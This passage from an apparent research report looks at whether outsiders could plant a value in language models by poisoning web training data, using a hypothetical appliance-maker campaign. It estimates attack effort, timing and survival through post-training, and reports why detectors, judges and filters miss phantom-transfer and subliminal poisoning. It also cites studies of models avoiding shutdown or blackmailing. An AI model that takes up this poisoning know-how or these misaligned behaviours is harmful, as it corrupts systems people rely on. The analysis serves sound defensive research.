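The previous section's estimate that 0.13% of comments aimed at random pages would reach a training corpus makes it possible to put rough numbers on the effort. These calculations are illustrations, since nobody has shown that any of the amounts would plant a value. If *T* is the number of tokens needed, *c* the number of tokens in a comment and *P* the probability of inclusion, then:

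$$\text{attempts} = \frac{T}{c \times P}$$

The table assumes comments of 50 tokens, about the average length in the tests by Graf and colleagues.

| Target | Tokens in the corpus | Comments that must survive | Attempts on random pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 comments | 12,500 | 250 | About 190,000 |
| The text in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents | 420,000 | 8,400 | About 6.5 million |
| The documents in model spec midtraining | 41 million | 820,000 | About 630 million |
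| 1% of a 10-trillion-token corpus | 100 billion | 2 billion | About 1.5 trillion |

Graf and colleagues use the figure of 250 to argue that comments are a practical way to install a backdoor. But the documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment averaged about 1,680 tokens, more than 30 times the length of a comment. If the amount of text matters as well as the number of documents, the number of attempts needed rises from 190,000 to several million.

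The target of 41 million tokens comes from model spec midtraining, the method Li and colleagues used to give models different reasons for the same cheese preferences. About 21 million of the 630 million attempts would land on pages that have comments. An attacker posting one comment per second on only those pages would need about eight months, even without moderators, spam filters or sites that require an account. A 50-token comment also has little room to explain why an AI holds a value, so even a successful campaign would not reproduce the documents Li and colleagues used.

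Whole articles suit the purpose better. At 1,000 tokens each, 41 million tokens would be 41,000 articles. Olmo 3's developers kept about 4% of web documents after filtering. At that rate, the attacker would have to publish about a million articles for 41,000 to survive. An appliance company's supporters would struggle to publish that many unnoticed, but the Pravda network published more than three times as many in 2024. The 4% is only a rough guide, because filters that remove near-copies might discard a larger share of a million articles making the same argument than of ordinary pages.

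Even 41 million tokens would be only 0.0004% of a 10-trillion-token corpus. Tice and colleagues added documents about AI during pretraining, at a share of about 1%. In a 10-trillion-token corpus, that share would be 100 billion tokens, about 2,400 times as much as 41 million. Placing 100 billion tokens through comments would take more attempts than there were web documents in Olmo 3's starting collection. But 41 million tokens is about 100 times the amount that made models produce gibberish.

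The same amount of planted text looks ample if its effect depends on the number of documents, but negligible if it depends on their share of the training data. The amount needed to plant a value probably falls between these two cases and depends on how much other text there is on the subject. It is therefore plausible that a government writing about its own affairs could plant enough text, but doubtful that a small group trying to change how an AI treats one company could.

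Developers' choices could raise or lower these numbers. If every planted article scored well enough to appear seven times, as the best documents do in the Olmo 3 team's example, about 6 million tokens of distinct text would give the model 41 million tokens of exposure. Articles with low scores would not appear in the training data.

### When the model sees the text

The amount needed also depends on when the text appears in training. Later text can weaken what a model learned earlier, which favours putting the planted text near the end. But as training proceeds, developers usually reduce the learning rate, which sets how much each batch of text changes the model. In the agent study, the rate fell a hundredfold over pretraining, so the final documents changed the weights much less than documents seen when the rate was near its peak.

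Souly and colleagues tested these effects separately. They took copies of the 6.9-billion-parameter model from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through, and near the end, and trained each copy at the same low learning rate on batches consisting entirely of poisoned examples. All three learned the German backdoor after about four batches, so the amount of earlier clean training made little difference. Clean training afterwards weakened the backdoor slowly.

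Timing mattered more in the fine-tuning experiments on a Llama model. When the poisoned examples came first, enough clean data afterwards almost eliminated the backdoor. About 100 poisoned examples at the end of training were enough to install it if the learning rate stayed constant, but poisoned examples at the end had little effect if the rate declined towards zero. Spreading them throughout training was the most reliable arrangement.

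This last result slightly favours an outsider, whose articles would be scattered anyway. In the pretraining tests, putting many poisoned examples in one batch also made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. But these findings come from backdoors with rare triggers. Scattering may help less with a value, because the text between planted articles could include other views on the same subject.

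Experiments on values have mostly put the documents near the end of training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh, who trained a model to care more about animals, note that it may have remembered their documents better because it learned them last. They suggest that mixing such documents in throughout pretraining could have a stronger effect. Their experiment can't show which placement works better because they tested only the later one.

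An outsider can't choose between these positions. An article's publication date affects which crawl collects it, but developers then shuffle documents from many crawls together. The main results from Zhang and colleagues, Souly and colleagues and the agent study all come from experiments that placed the poison at random positions, which fairly approximates what an outsider could expect. An article might appear again later in training if the developer also selected it for midtraining. The developer would make that choice using its own quality scores and benchmark tests, possibly years after the article was published.

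## Whether a planted value survives later training

Orrinvale's articles would enter training early, so a planted value would have to survive midtraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning and any fine-tuning that a customer adds. Later training could weaken the value even without addressing its subject, or could supply examples that another value explains better. The experiments described so far had mixed results. A backdoor stated in plain prose survived clean post-training, but a preference between rival companies mostly faded, especially in larger models. Neither came with reasons that connected it to what an AI is like. The best evidence on values that do come with such reasons is from documents about how AIs behave and why.

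### Documents about AI in pretraining

Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. For some models, they added synthetic documents that made up about 1% of the tokens at both stages. These included news articles, research papers and film plots, and each described an AI in a high-stakes situation. The AI behaved well in one set of documents and badly in the other, and the documents explained why it had rejected the alternative.

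The team then gave the models 4,174 questions, each offering an AI two courses of action. The worse option, such as avoiding a shutdown, would help an AI pursue almost any aims of its own. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

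Without added documents, the model chose the worse option 45% of the time on the first group of questions. Documents about good behaviour cut this to 9%, but documents about bad behaviour raised it only to 51%. On the textbook questions, documents about good behaviour cut the rate from 40% to 6%, and those about bad behaviour made no difference.

All the models then had the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations followed by preference training. The team also trained versions that saw the documents only during midtraining, or only in a short extra stage of 1 billion tokens at the end. The table shows how often each model chose the worse option. The post-training figures come from tests without a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation).

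| Documents added | When | Before post-training | After post-training | After, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45% | 35% | 29% |
| Good behaviour | Throughout | 9% | 13% | 10% |
| Good behaviour | Midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| Good behaviour | Extra stage at the end | 1% | 15% | 13% |
| Bad behaviour | Throughout | 51% | 27% | 19% |
| Bad behaviour | Midtraining only | 67% | 45% | 38% |
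| Bad behaviour | Extra stage at the end | 74% | 46% | 39% |

The good documents had a lasting effect. Adding half a billion tokens of them at the end worked nearly as well as spreading eleven times as many throughout. Adding the same half billion in midtraining worked noticeably worse. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be chance.

Tice and colleagues also continued training the finished models on 1.86 million harmless conversations, consisting of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The rates stayed roughly where post-training had left them, so an effect that survives post-training may also survive a customer's fine-tuning. But there was no sign of a dormant tendency coming back, since the model trained throughout on text about bad behaviour did not return towards its earlier 51%.

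The documents had a narrow effect. They barely changed the models' answers to a standard personality questionnaire, and post-training removed most of the differences on a second questionnaire about traits such as narcissism. The documents also gave no protection against fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, which made all the models broadly misaligned, including those trained on documents about well-behaved AIs.

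### What the asymmetry means for an attacker

Bad documents added late in pretraining raised the rate to about 70% before post-training and left it about ten percentage points above the baseline afterwards, even on the textbook questions. Someone who controlled the last stages of pretraining could therefore plant a bad tendency that lasts. This may be easier than it seems from the table's other results, in which good documents lowered the rate by 36 percentage points and bad ones raised it by only 6.

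An outsider's articles, however, would be scattered through the corpus. The model that read about bad behaviour in this way, throughout training, finished post-training better behaved than the model with no added documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training. They don't have a full explanation, and this model had already begun to improve during midtraining, while it was still reading documents about bad behaviour.

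Existing web text probably explains part of the asymmetry. When the team removed most text about AI from the corpus, without adding anything, the rate before post-training fell from 45% to 31%. The web already contains many stories of dangerous machines, so more of them would add little, while thousands of detailed accounts of AIs behaving well were new. That fits Jose and Stastny's distinction between new and existing associations, and suggests that the asymmetry would matter less for an obscure company like Orrinvale.

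Post-training also reinforces the good documents and works against the bad ones, because developers train models to behave well. They don't train models for or against Orrinvale. But the fictional articles present the preference as part of being a good assistant, so training that rewards good behaviour might reinforce it too. No experiment has tested whether a self-serving value does better when documents present it as a virtue.

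Tice and colleagues briefly consider misuse and expect little danger from documents about bad behaviour, because the effect is modest and there are simpler ways to make a model misbehave. Those simpler ways require being able to train the model, which someone who can only publish web pages can't do. The quantity of text involved protects developers from such outsiders, since the documents in this experiment came to 5.5 billion tokens.

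### OpenAI's replication

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's commercial reasoning models. Korbak and colleagues made three versions of a pretrained model. They trained one on about 230,000 of the documents about good behaviour (340 million tokens) and another on the same amount about bad behaviour. The third skipped this step. All three then had supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems. The team left out safety training, so the later data did not deliberately reward or punish the behaviour in the documents.

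The effect was weaker on tests that were less similar to the documents. On the original multiple-choice questions, the versions came out in the expected order, though with smaller gaps than in the first study. The versions trained on good and bad documents scored about the same on five of seven conversation tests. The good documents led to less blackmail, but the bad documents led to better answers on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. In tests where the model acted as an agent and could secretly break rules or cheat on impossible coding tasks, the average scores of the three versions did not differ significantly. Further reinforcement learning changed the conversation and agent scores more than the documents did.

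This is a problem for anyone trying to plant a value, because a planted value has to influence choices in situations very different from the text that taught it. Most of the documents' influence disappeared even though the later training left plenty of room for it. In the conversation tests, the model scored at least as well with either kind of document as it did without them. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made the subject of AI alignment more prominent to the model, whichever side they took. If so, articles praising Orrinvale might make a model more likely to bring up the company without making it more favourable towards it.

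OpenAI notes that the result is limited because the company tried only fictional scenarios about other AIs, and 340 million tokens may have been too few. Values planted through documents that describe the model's own principles might last longer.

### When later training helps or hurts

Anthropic's experience supports that possibility, since the benefit of documents about Claude's constitution lasted through reinforcement learning. But Kutasov and colleagues chose tasks meant to make the model less harmful, so the training rewarded much the same behaviour that the documents described. OpenAI rewarded correct answers to mathematics and coding problems. This difference could explain why the effect lasted at Anthropic and faded at OpenAI, although the documents also differed. Orrinvale's supporters can't expect a developer to reward loyalty to Orrinvale in later training.

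The type of later training may matter too. In Brazilek and Tidmarsh's work on compassion towards animals, unrelated supervised fine-tuning wore away the effect of the documents, but reinforcement learning that rewarded generally helpful answers did not. The document-trained model's score fell from 77% to 48% after only 2,500 unrelated fine-tuning examples. It rose to 52% after 5,000, but by then a comparison model trained on compassionate answers had risen from 40% to 52% without any more training data about animals. Scores on the test evidently depend on skill at answering questions as well as compassion, so they can't show exactly how much of the value was left.

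Brazilek and Tidmarsh point out that Tice and colleagues found the opposite about supervised fine-tuning. They suspect the order of training explains the difference, because they trained on their documents after the model had already learned to be an assistant, while Tice and colleagues started from scratch. Quantity probably matters too, since Tice and colleagues used about a thousand times as many tokens of documents. An outsider would have the advantage of Tice and colleagues' training order, but not of their quantity of documents.

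In at least one case, a planted association survived a large amount of unrelated training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens about the special mode in which an AI may behave unsafely. They then fine-tuned it on 200,000 ordinary conversations, about 258 million tokens, that never mentioned the mode. The association still affected what the model learned when it was then trained on risky advice, although that advice came with a system prompt naming the mode.

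### What ambiguous examples brought out

The ship-dispatching experiment shows most clearly how later data can bring out a planted value or remove it. Baines and colleagues trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air on documents about the charter and a control copy on unrelated text. They then trained both on general instructions and on the 8,192 ambiguous dispatching examples.

The team's full results show that before the ambiguous examples, the charter-trained model picked the charter's crew 33% of the time and the most profitable crew 14% of the time, while the control model picked them 16% and 7% of the time. Both models therefore favoured the charter's crew by a little over 2 to 1. After the examples, the charter-trained model picked the charter's crew 90% of the time and the most profitable crew 7% of the time, while the control model preferred the profitable crew by 55% to 37%. Two smaller Gemma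 models showed similar patterns.

The value seems to have been dormant, since the documents made little difference to the balance of choices until harmless fine-tuning. But the early tests don't reliably show what the models would have chosen if they had understood the task. The charter-trained model gave unusable answers 26% of the time and the control model 57%, and both often picked a crew that neither rule would choose. A model trained on documents about profit already leaned towards profit before it saw any dispatching examples, so its value was partly visible before fine-tuning.

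### 164 conflicting examples

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with cases where the two rules disagreed and the assistant followed the rule the documents had not taught.

| Midtraining documents | Choice measured | Ambiguous examples only | With 164 conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | Charter's crew | 90% | 13% |
| Charter, about five times as much text | Charter's crew | 89% | 17% |
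| Unrelated text | Charter's crew | 37% | 5% |
| Profit | Most profitable crew | 92% | 46% |
| Unrelated text | Most profitable crew | 55% | 9% |

The documents still had some influence after training on the conflicting examples, since the charter-trained model followed the charter 13% of the time, compared with 5% for the control model. The profit-trained model kept much more of its original preference, but this was the only clear case of resistance the team found. Using five times as much text about the charter added only four percentage points. This is a poor trade for an attacker, because the extra text takes far more resources than a few more counterexamples would.

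The conflicting examples also made the models more sensitive to cost. After ambiguous training, the charter-trained model kept choosing the charter's crew even as the price of doing so rose. After the 164 conflicting examples, it followed the charter much less often as the price rose. In a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on the charter, a reminder that named the charter did little to increase compliance. Only writing out the rules in the prompt increased it significantly.

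### The arithmetic of conflict

The odds formula introduced with the cheese example shows how strong each conflicting example was. Going from 90% to 13% means that the odds of following the charter fell from 9 to 1 in favour to about 6.7 to 1 against. The 8,028 ambiguous examples leave the odds unchanged, as before. If *r* is the ratio for each conflicting example, then:

$$\frac{0.13}{0.87} = \frac{0.90}{0.10} \times r^{164}, \qquad r \approx 0.975$$

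Each conflicting example reduced the odds in favor of the planted value by about 2.5%. At that rate, the developer would need 87 examples to bring odds of 9 to 1 down to even, and 182 for odds of 99 to 1. If an attacker multiplied the starting odds by eleven, the developer would therefore need fewer than 100 additional examples.

The numbers are useful for comparison, but choice rates are not literal beliefs. An assistant that always followed the charter would never choose the cheaper crew when the charter ruled it out. To someone inferring which rule the assistant follows, one example of that choice should be almost conclusive, with a ratio near 0 rather than 0.975. Training instead changes a network in small steps and passes over the same examples more than once. The ratio also varies between models, and is about 0.985 for the control model and 0.984 for the profit-trained one.

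The results of another of the team's experiments don't fit the formula at all. The team made 10% of the examples favour the charter, 10% favour profit and left the rest ambiguous. Under the formula, the two kinds of evidence should roughly cancel, leaving each model with the preference that its documents gave it. If one kind were stronger, both models should shift in the same direction. Instead, the charter-trained model's preference for the charter weakened, as did the profit-trained model's preference for profit, and most of the documents' effect disappeared. Training on clear examples of both kinds seems to make a model rely less on the earlier documents. A developer might therefore weaken a planted value without knowing which side it favours, by including varied and decisive examples on the subject.

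Values planted through documents survive later training better when thousands of fine-tuning examples support them. In their replication of the agentic misalignment tests, Baines and colleagues replaced some of the good examples with bad ones. With 2% bad examples, the document-trained Qwen2.5 model's rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31%, while a model without the documents reached 65%. The document-trained model reached 67%, about the original model's rate before any of this training, only when 20% of the examples were bad. Qwen3 changed more slowly and did not return to its original rate until 80% were bad. For Qwen2.5, each of the first 200 or so bad examples raised the odds of a harmful action by about 1%, less than half the effect of a conflicting example in the charter experiment.

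*Constitutional Midtraining* (Cho, Tice and colleagues, 2026) studied documents based on a written constitution. According to Baines and colleagues, the paper found that the documents helped in several settings, but helped less when a model had to resist active pressure or when fine-tuning conflicted with them. That fits the pattern in the shipping and Qwen experiments.

### The part of a value that nobody demonstrates

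A planted value can also fail because fine-tuning demonstrates only part of it. In the Orrinvale case, the shopping conversations never show the favouritism, which is the part the attacker wants. In the charter experiments, compliance was weak on the clauses that fine-tuning left out, reaching at most 53%.

A second invented world gave a worse result for rules that fine-tuning did not demonstrate. Baines and colleagues wrote documents about "Python 4", a fictional version of the programming language with odd rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons. Fine-tuning then demonstrated four of the rules and left out four others. As fine-tuning went on, models of every size tested followed the demonstrated rules more and the others less. In a separate test with reinforcement learning on a reasoning model, use of the undemonstrated rules rose but levelled off at around 20%, while use of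 the demonstrated rules passed 70%.

Programming conventions are not values, and a model may extend a principle more easily than an arbitrary rule about semicolons. Still, part of what the documents taught faded even though every fine-tuning example agreed with them. A model that sees thousands of solutions without a certain feature may learn to omit it. Similarly, thousands of shopping conversations that never mention Orrinvale could teach a model to recommend repairable goods from other companies.

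Reinforcement learning weakened the charter's influence too. The team compared it with supervised fine-tuning on a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model, using only ambiguous tasks. When the model answered without written reasoning, the charter-trained version was still well ahead of the control in following the charter after supervised fine-tuning. The paper gives this gap as 34% in one place and 20 percentage points in another. After reinforcement learning, the gap was only 8%, and both versions slightly preferred profit. Any correct choice earned the reward, whatever rule produced it, and finding the cheapest crew may be easier to learn than applying a charter with several tests and tie-breakers. If so, any planted value that takes more effort to apply than a rival explanation would be at the same disadvantage.

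### Whether models treat synthetic text differently

Nearly all this evidence comes from synthetic documents, while the web contains both synthetic text and text that people wrote for their own reasons. *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, an online essay from 2026, argues that capable models may come to treat the two differently, because synthetic documents describe events and studies that the rest of the corpus never mentions. Models are good at working out where a text came from, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that they can learn to give less weight to sources that have proved unreliable. A model might therefore learn what the documents contain without treating it as true. The essay also suggests that a model might become distrustful and deceptive if it later realised that its developers had invented part of its picture of the world.

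The author calls this speculative, and commenters raised several objections. One cited Slocum and colleagues (2025), who found that the stated reliability of a document's source made little or no difference to how well models absorbed it. Another doubted that a model could judge its training data in this way while still in pretraining. The same commenter noted that developers use synthetic text for many other purposes, so documents about alignment would not stand out. The developer could also state in the documents that they are synthetic. The author replied that Slocum and colleagues used about 20 million tokens, while the dataset from Tice and colleagues has 11 billion. Slocum and colleagues had also found that planted beliefs which contradict basic knowledge of the world are brittle, and that models represent them differently from genuine knowledge.

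The fear of a resentful model has no experimental support. The simpler claim, that models give less weight to text that nothing else in the corpus supports, matters more for planted values. Orrinvale's supporters could publish thousands of articles, but their claims would not appear in repair forums, court records or newspapers. A government can get people outside its campaign to report, quote and argue about its claims, and a model might absorb such text more deeply. If so, experiments on synthetic documents could overstate a small group's ability to plant values and understate a state's.

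Tice and colleagues tested the influence of ordinary web text by removing most writing about AI from the pretraining corpus. This lowered the model's rate of bad choices by 14 points when measured before post-training, but by only 4 points when measured afterwards. Their filter was crude and removed more than 9% of the pretraining documents, including many neutral ones about machine learning. Still, the result suggests that post-training can greatly reduce the influence of even a very large body of text that was not written to train a model.

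### The fine-tuning data an attacker would need

For the Orrinvale attack to work, the later data would need many examples that are more likely to come from an assistant that favours Orrinvale than from an ordinary one, so that training moves the model towards that character. It would also need very few examples in which the assistant chooses a rival over Orrinvale. Ideally, some examples would show the favouritism itself, since models learn the demonstrated parts of a value much more reliably than the rest.

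Real post-training data has gaps. Tice and colleagues used about 150,000 safety examples from public datasets, but most of these cover dangerous requests and toxic language, with little on how an AI should act when its own interests are at stake. Kutasov and colleagues partly corrected a gap in Anthropic's data on tool use by adding tool descriptions to existing training tasks that didn't require the tools. If developers can leave such gaps in an area they care about, they have probably never checked what their data implies about Orrinvale, a maker of household appliances, and most pipelines likely include nothing about it.

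Fine-tuning datasets contain many examples of general impartiality, such as conversations in which an assistant compares products or sets out both sides of a question. Ordinary conversations can make a model more impartial, as Bhatia and colleagues found when training on WildChat made a model more neutral about immigration. Nobody has tested whether such examples count as conflicting data for a narrow loyalty, such as a preference for one appliance maker. A useful experiment would plant that preference, fine-tune the model on even-handed comparisons of cars and phones, and then ask it about appliances.

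It is also unclear how many conflicting examples a developer would need in a full-sized dataset. A few hundred might be enough if the absolute number matters, but if the share matters, 2% of Olmo 3's 2.3 million fine-tuning examples would be about 46,000, which is still manageable for a developer who knows what to correct.

The data most likely to determine whether the planted preference survives may come from a customer. A shop that fine-tunes a model on its own sales conversations will have thousands of examples about appliances. If it mainly sells appliances from Orrinvale's rivals, those examples could remove the preference without anyone knowing it was there. A shop that mainly sells Orrinvale's appliances would teach the model to favour the company even if the model had never seen the planted articles.

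## Finding planted documents in the corpus

A developer who removed Orrinvale's articles before training would not have to worry about how long their effect lasts. Routine filters would discard many of the articles by accident, as they discard most comments on other people's pages, but those filters weren't built to find planted text. The first difficulty in looking for planted documents is that they are so rare that even a very accurate detector would mostly flag documents that nobody planted.

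### 41,000 articles in a billion documents

Suppose that 41,000 planted articles, the number estimated earlier from Li and colleagues' work, sit in a corpus of a billion documents. A detector catches 99% of them (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of everything else (its false-alarm rate). It would catch 40,590 planted articles, along with about 10 million innocent documents. If *π* is the planted share of the corpus, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

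$$\text{planted share of flagged documents} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The last column of the table assumes a reviewer who spends one minute on each flagged document and works 250 eight-hour days a year.

| Recall | False-alarm rate | Documents flagged | Planted share | Time to read them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 10 million | 0.4% | 84 years |
| 99% | 0.01% | 141,000 | 29% | 14 months |
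| 10% | 0.0001% | 5,100 | 80% | 11 days |

The detector in the last row would probably be the most useful, even though it misses nine in ten planted articles. A defender needs only a few clear examples to discover the campaign. After reading a handful of articles about Orrinvale and AI, a reviewer could search the corpus for the company's name and find most of the others.

These rates are invented. The measured ones come from related tasks, such as recognising machine-written text.

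### Machine-written text

Anyone who needs 41,000 articles will probably have a language model write them, so a developer might start by looking for machine-written text, but the web now contains a great deal of it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and estimated that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. Among pages only in English, the share was 33%. The estimated share was also higher on sites that few others link to (27.5%), which would include a new blog about appliances, than on the most central sites (11.6%).

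Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would flag about 240 million documents in a billion. If all 41,000 planted articles were among them, the articles would make up 0.017% of the flagged documents. Developers also commission synthetic text, so they can't treat machine authorship as a sign of malice.

Estimates of the amount of AI-written text online vary widely. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English-language pages from July 2026, though on more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. They and Visokay and colleagues used the same open detector, Open Pangram. The estimates probably differ partly because Visokay and colleagues corrected for machine-written text that the detector misses, and left out pages with very little text.

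That correction matters because detectors perform worse on the web than on benchmarks. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram to wrongly flag 1% of human-written benchmark texts. On real pages from before 2022, when the web had almost no machine-written text, it wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language. The errors clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them. Pangram 4, a commercial detector from the same company, flagged only 2 of 20,100 such pages.

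Open detectors also become outdated quickly. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) describes a system that relies on an open detector called Binoculars. On test websites built with nine language models released in 2026, the system missed every site from five of the models. Pangram's commercial detector classified all 1,320 pages in a separate test correctly, but at more than 300 times the cost. The paper estimates that checking 100,000 sites with Pangram, at 15 pages each, would cost over $100,000. At that price, checking a billion pages would cost about $70 million, and the developer would still have 240 million suspect pages.

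### Topic filters and language-model judges

Orrinvale's articles stand out more by their subject, because they describe what a good AI assistant is like. A topic filter could set aside every document about AI for closer inspection. If it flagged 9% of documents, as Tice and colleagues' crude filter did, it would set aside about 90 million of the billion documents, or 2,200 for every planted article.

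A language model could then judge each of the 90 million. This works better when the model is told exactly what to look for. In Draganov, Dur and colleagues' *Phantom Transfer* (2026), a judge that had to work out for itself which themes looked suspicious wrongly flagged 7.8% of a clean fine-tuning dataset. When told what to look for, the judge caught every example in two poisoned datasets from Betley and colleagues, one of facts that fit Adolf Hitler and one about Israeli dishes, and wrongly flagged at most 0.07% of the clean examples.

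If a judge did equally well on the 90 million documents about AI, it would flag 63,000 innocent ones along with the 41,000 planted articles, so about 39% of what it flagged would be planted. This estimate is optimistic, because sincere writing about AI is harder to tell apart from planted writing than a random fine-tuning example is. It also assumes the developer knows which value to ask about. Explanatory documents have to state their value openly, so a judge asked about favouritism towards companies would probably catch Orrinvale's articles. If the developer asked whether a text promotes any value, the judge would also flag sermons, editorials and a good deal of fiction.

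Planted documents are hard to find mainly because each one, read alone, is usually harmless. An article arguing that assistants should recommend repairable goods, and naming a company that makes them, need not contain anything false, toxic or illegal. A columnist who likes the company could have written it. Whether the article is part of an attack depends on who arranged for thousands like it to exist and why, and neither fact appears in the text.

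### The cost of removing too much

A developer who deleted everything the filter flags, including the false alarms, would lose the writing that most resembles planted documents. This includes science fiction about machines, philosophy, AI safety research, and advocacy such as Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents about animals. A model trained without any of it would know less about how people argue over AI and would be less useful to people who work on the subject.

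Deletion might not make the model behave worse, since Tice and colleagues' model made slightly fewer bad choices when trained without most writing about AI. After filtering, a developer could also add its own documents about good behaviour, such as the constitution and stories that Anthropic used. But the developer would then be nearly the only source of what the model learned about how an AI should behave, and novelists, critics and campaigners would lose influence they had gained honestly.

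Keeping flagged documents but not repeating them would be less drastic than deleting them. In the Olmo 3 team's example, the best-scoring pages appear seven times. Limiting pages about AI values to one appearance would then cut a planted article's exposure by up to six sevenths.

### Subliminal learning

A judge can only catch a value that the text expresses. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025 and published in *Nature* in April 2026, a model picks up a trait from unrelated text. They told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After removing everything but the numbers, they fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same model on the lists. The student named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, compared with 12% for students of a neutral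 teacher.

The effect usually requires the teacher and student to start from the same model. Cloud and colleagues proved that one sufficiently small training step on such a teacher's output moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the output is about. An outsider writing for the web doesn't normally have the unfinished model that a developer is about to train.

Subliminal learning is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found in open models that it appeared when they trained only the small set of weights LoRA adds, and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen model named wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in fine-tuning and in 13% when tested with none, compared with 9% before fine-tuning. Pretraining changes all the weights and has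 no system prompt, so these results make subliminal learning an unlikely way to poison a web corpus. It's unclear whether they apply to GPT-4.1, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

### Phantom transfer

Draganov and colleagues developed an attack that doesn't require the teacher and student to share a model. Their teacher was told to favour Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom while giving short answers to general instructions from Alpaca. The team then deleted every answer in which a keyword list or a model judge found a sign of the target. Students from other model families still picked up the preference. The team measured this by asking each student 50 versions of "Name your favourite…" and counting how often it named the target. Models trained on clean answers almost never named it.

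The table shows how GPT-4.1 responded after three defences. The first, a control, removed a random tenth of the data. The second gave a judge a full description of the attack, including the target. The third had another model paraphrase every answer.

| Target | Poisoned examples the informed judge caught | Named target, random removal | Named target, informed judge | Named target, paraphrasing |
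|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 1.4% | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Reagan | 2.3% | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 2.8% | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.8% | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Filters based on unusual word counts did no better, catching at most 5.4%. They flagged clean data about as often as poisoned data, so they were hardly detecting the attack. Draganov and colleagues also trained a classifier on examples of the poison. It chose correctly among five categories about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and it stopped the attack only for Stalin.

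Four other defences that look for outliers also failed, but the test was difficult because every example in the main datasets was poisoned, leaving no clean majority for comparison. The preference was also simpler than a planted value, since the team asked about favourites and did not test choices in unrelated areas.

The most reassuring result for pretraining is that the effect depended on the poisoned share of the data. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. This fits the earlier argument that clean text competes with a broad preference but not with a rare trigger. Among a billion documents, 41,000 would be 0.004%. The attack is a more serious concern for developers who download or buy a fine-tuning dataset, because a single supplier may have written all of it.

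### Bias in stories and code

In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (August 2026), Cho, Kim and colleagues reported a similar attack using social stereotypes. They first weakened a teacher model's safety training, then gave it a stereotype about Muslims, Black people, men or the poor and had it write stories, code and mathematics. They filtered out every example that referred to the group, fine-tuned student models on the rest using LoRA, and asked them questions that the available information couldn't answer. A model's bias score rises when it chooses the stereotyped group instead of saying the answer is unknown.

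| Student | Rise in bias score, stories | Rise in bias score, code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | +25.2 | +15.8 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | +19.5 | +2.5 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | +16.4 | +5.5 |

These averages are mostly based on the highest score reached at any point in training, which overstates the attack's effect. Mathematics data had almost no effect, probably because there is little freedom in how to write a correct solution. The attack was also much weaker when the teacher came from another model family. With data written by Llama, the average rise for Mistral fell from 19.3 to 6.6, and OLMo's bias score went down slightly.

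Cho and colleagues also devised a test that examines a dataset as a whole. It measures how much more probable each response *r<sub>i</sub>* to a prompt *p<sub>i</sub>* becomes when the model first reads a sentence *s* stating the suspected bias:

$$w_i = \log P(r_i \mid p_i, s) - \log P(r_i \mid p_i)$$

The test averages *w* over the dataset and compares the result with the averages for 20 control sentences of the same form about neutral things, such as volcanoes. It flags the dataset if the average for the suspected bias is more than three standard deviations above the controls' mean. It flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones, but with only 12 neutral datasets, the actual false-alarm rate could be above 20%. The defender also has to name the bias in advance and score the data with the model that generated it. Scoring with a different model produced false alarms.

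### Searching for an unknown trait

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, tried to remove the need to name the trait. Their method fine-tunes the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher and records how each run changes the weights. A skill such as coding should change them by different amounts in different runs, whereas a trait that affects everything the teacher writes should change them by nearly the same amount each time. For any direction *v* in the space of weights, they define its inconsistency as:

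$$\rho(v) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{\bar{c}(v)^2}$$

Here *c̄*(*v*) is the average change along *v* across the runs, and Var(*v*) is its variance. The method looks for a direction with low inconsistency, then exaggerates the change in that direction until the model mentions the trait in answers about other things. It recovered hidden animal preferences in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The method always returns some direction, so a person must still decide whether the result is a trait.

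This could help a developer check a supplier who provides several datasets. It doesn't transfer easily to a web corpus, where millions of authors wrote the documents and nobody knows which ones to group together. A developer also can't show that a suspicious batch is safe by training a model on only that batch, since Clarke and colleagues found that some poison takes effect only when mixed with clean data.

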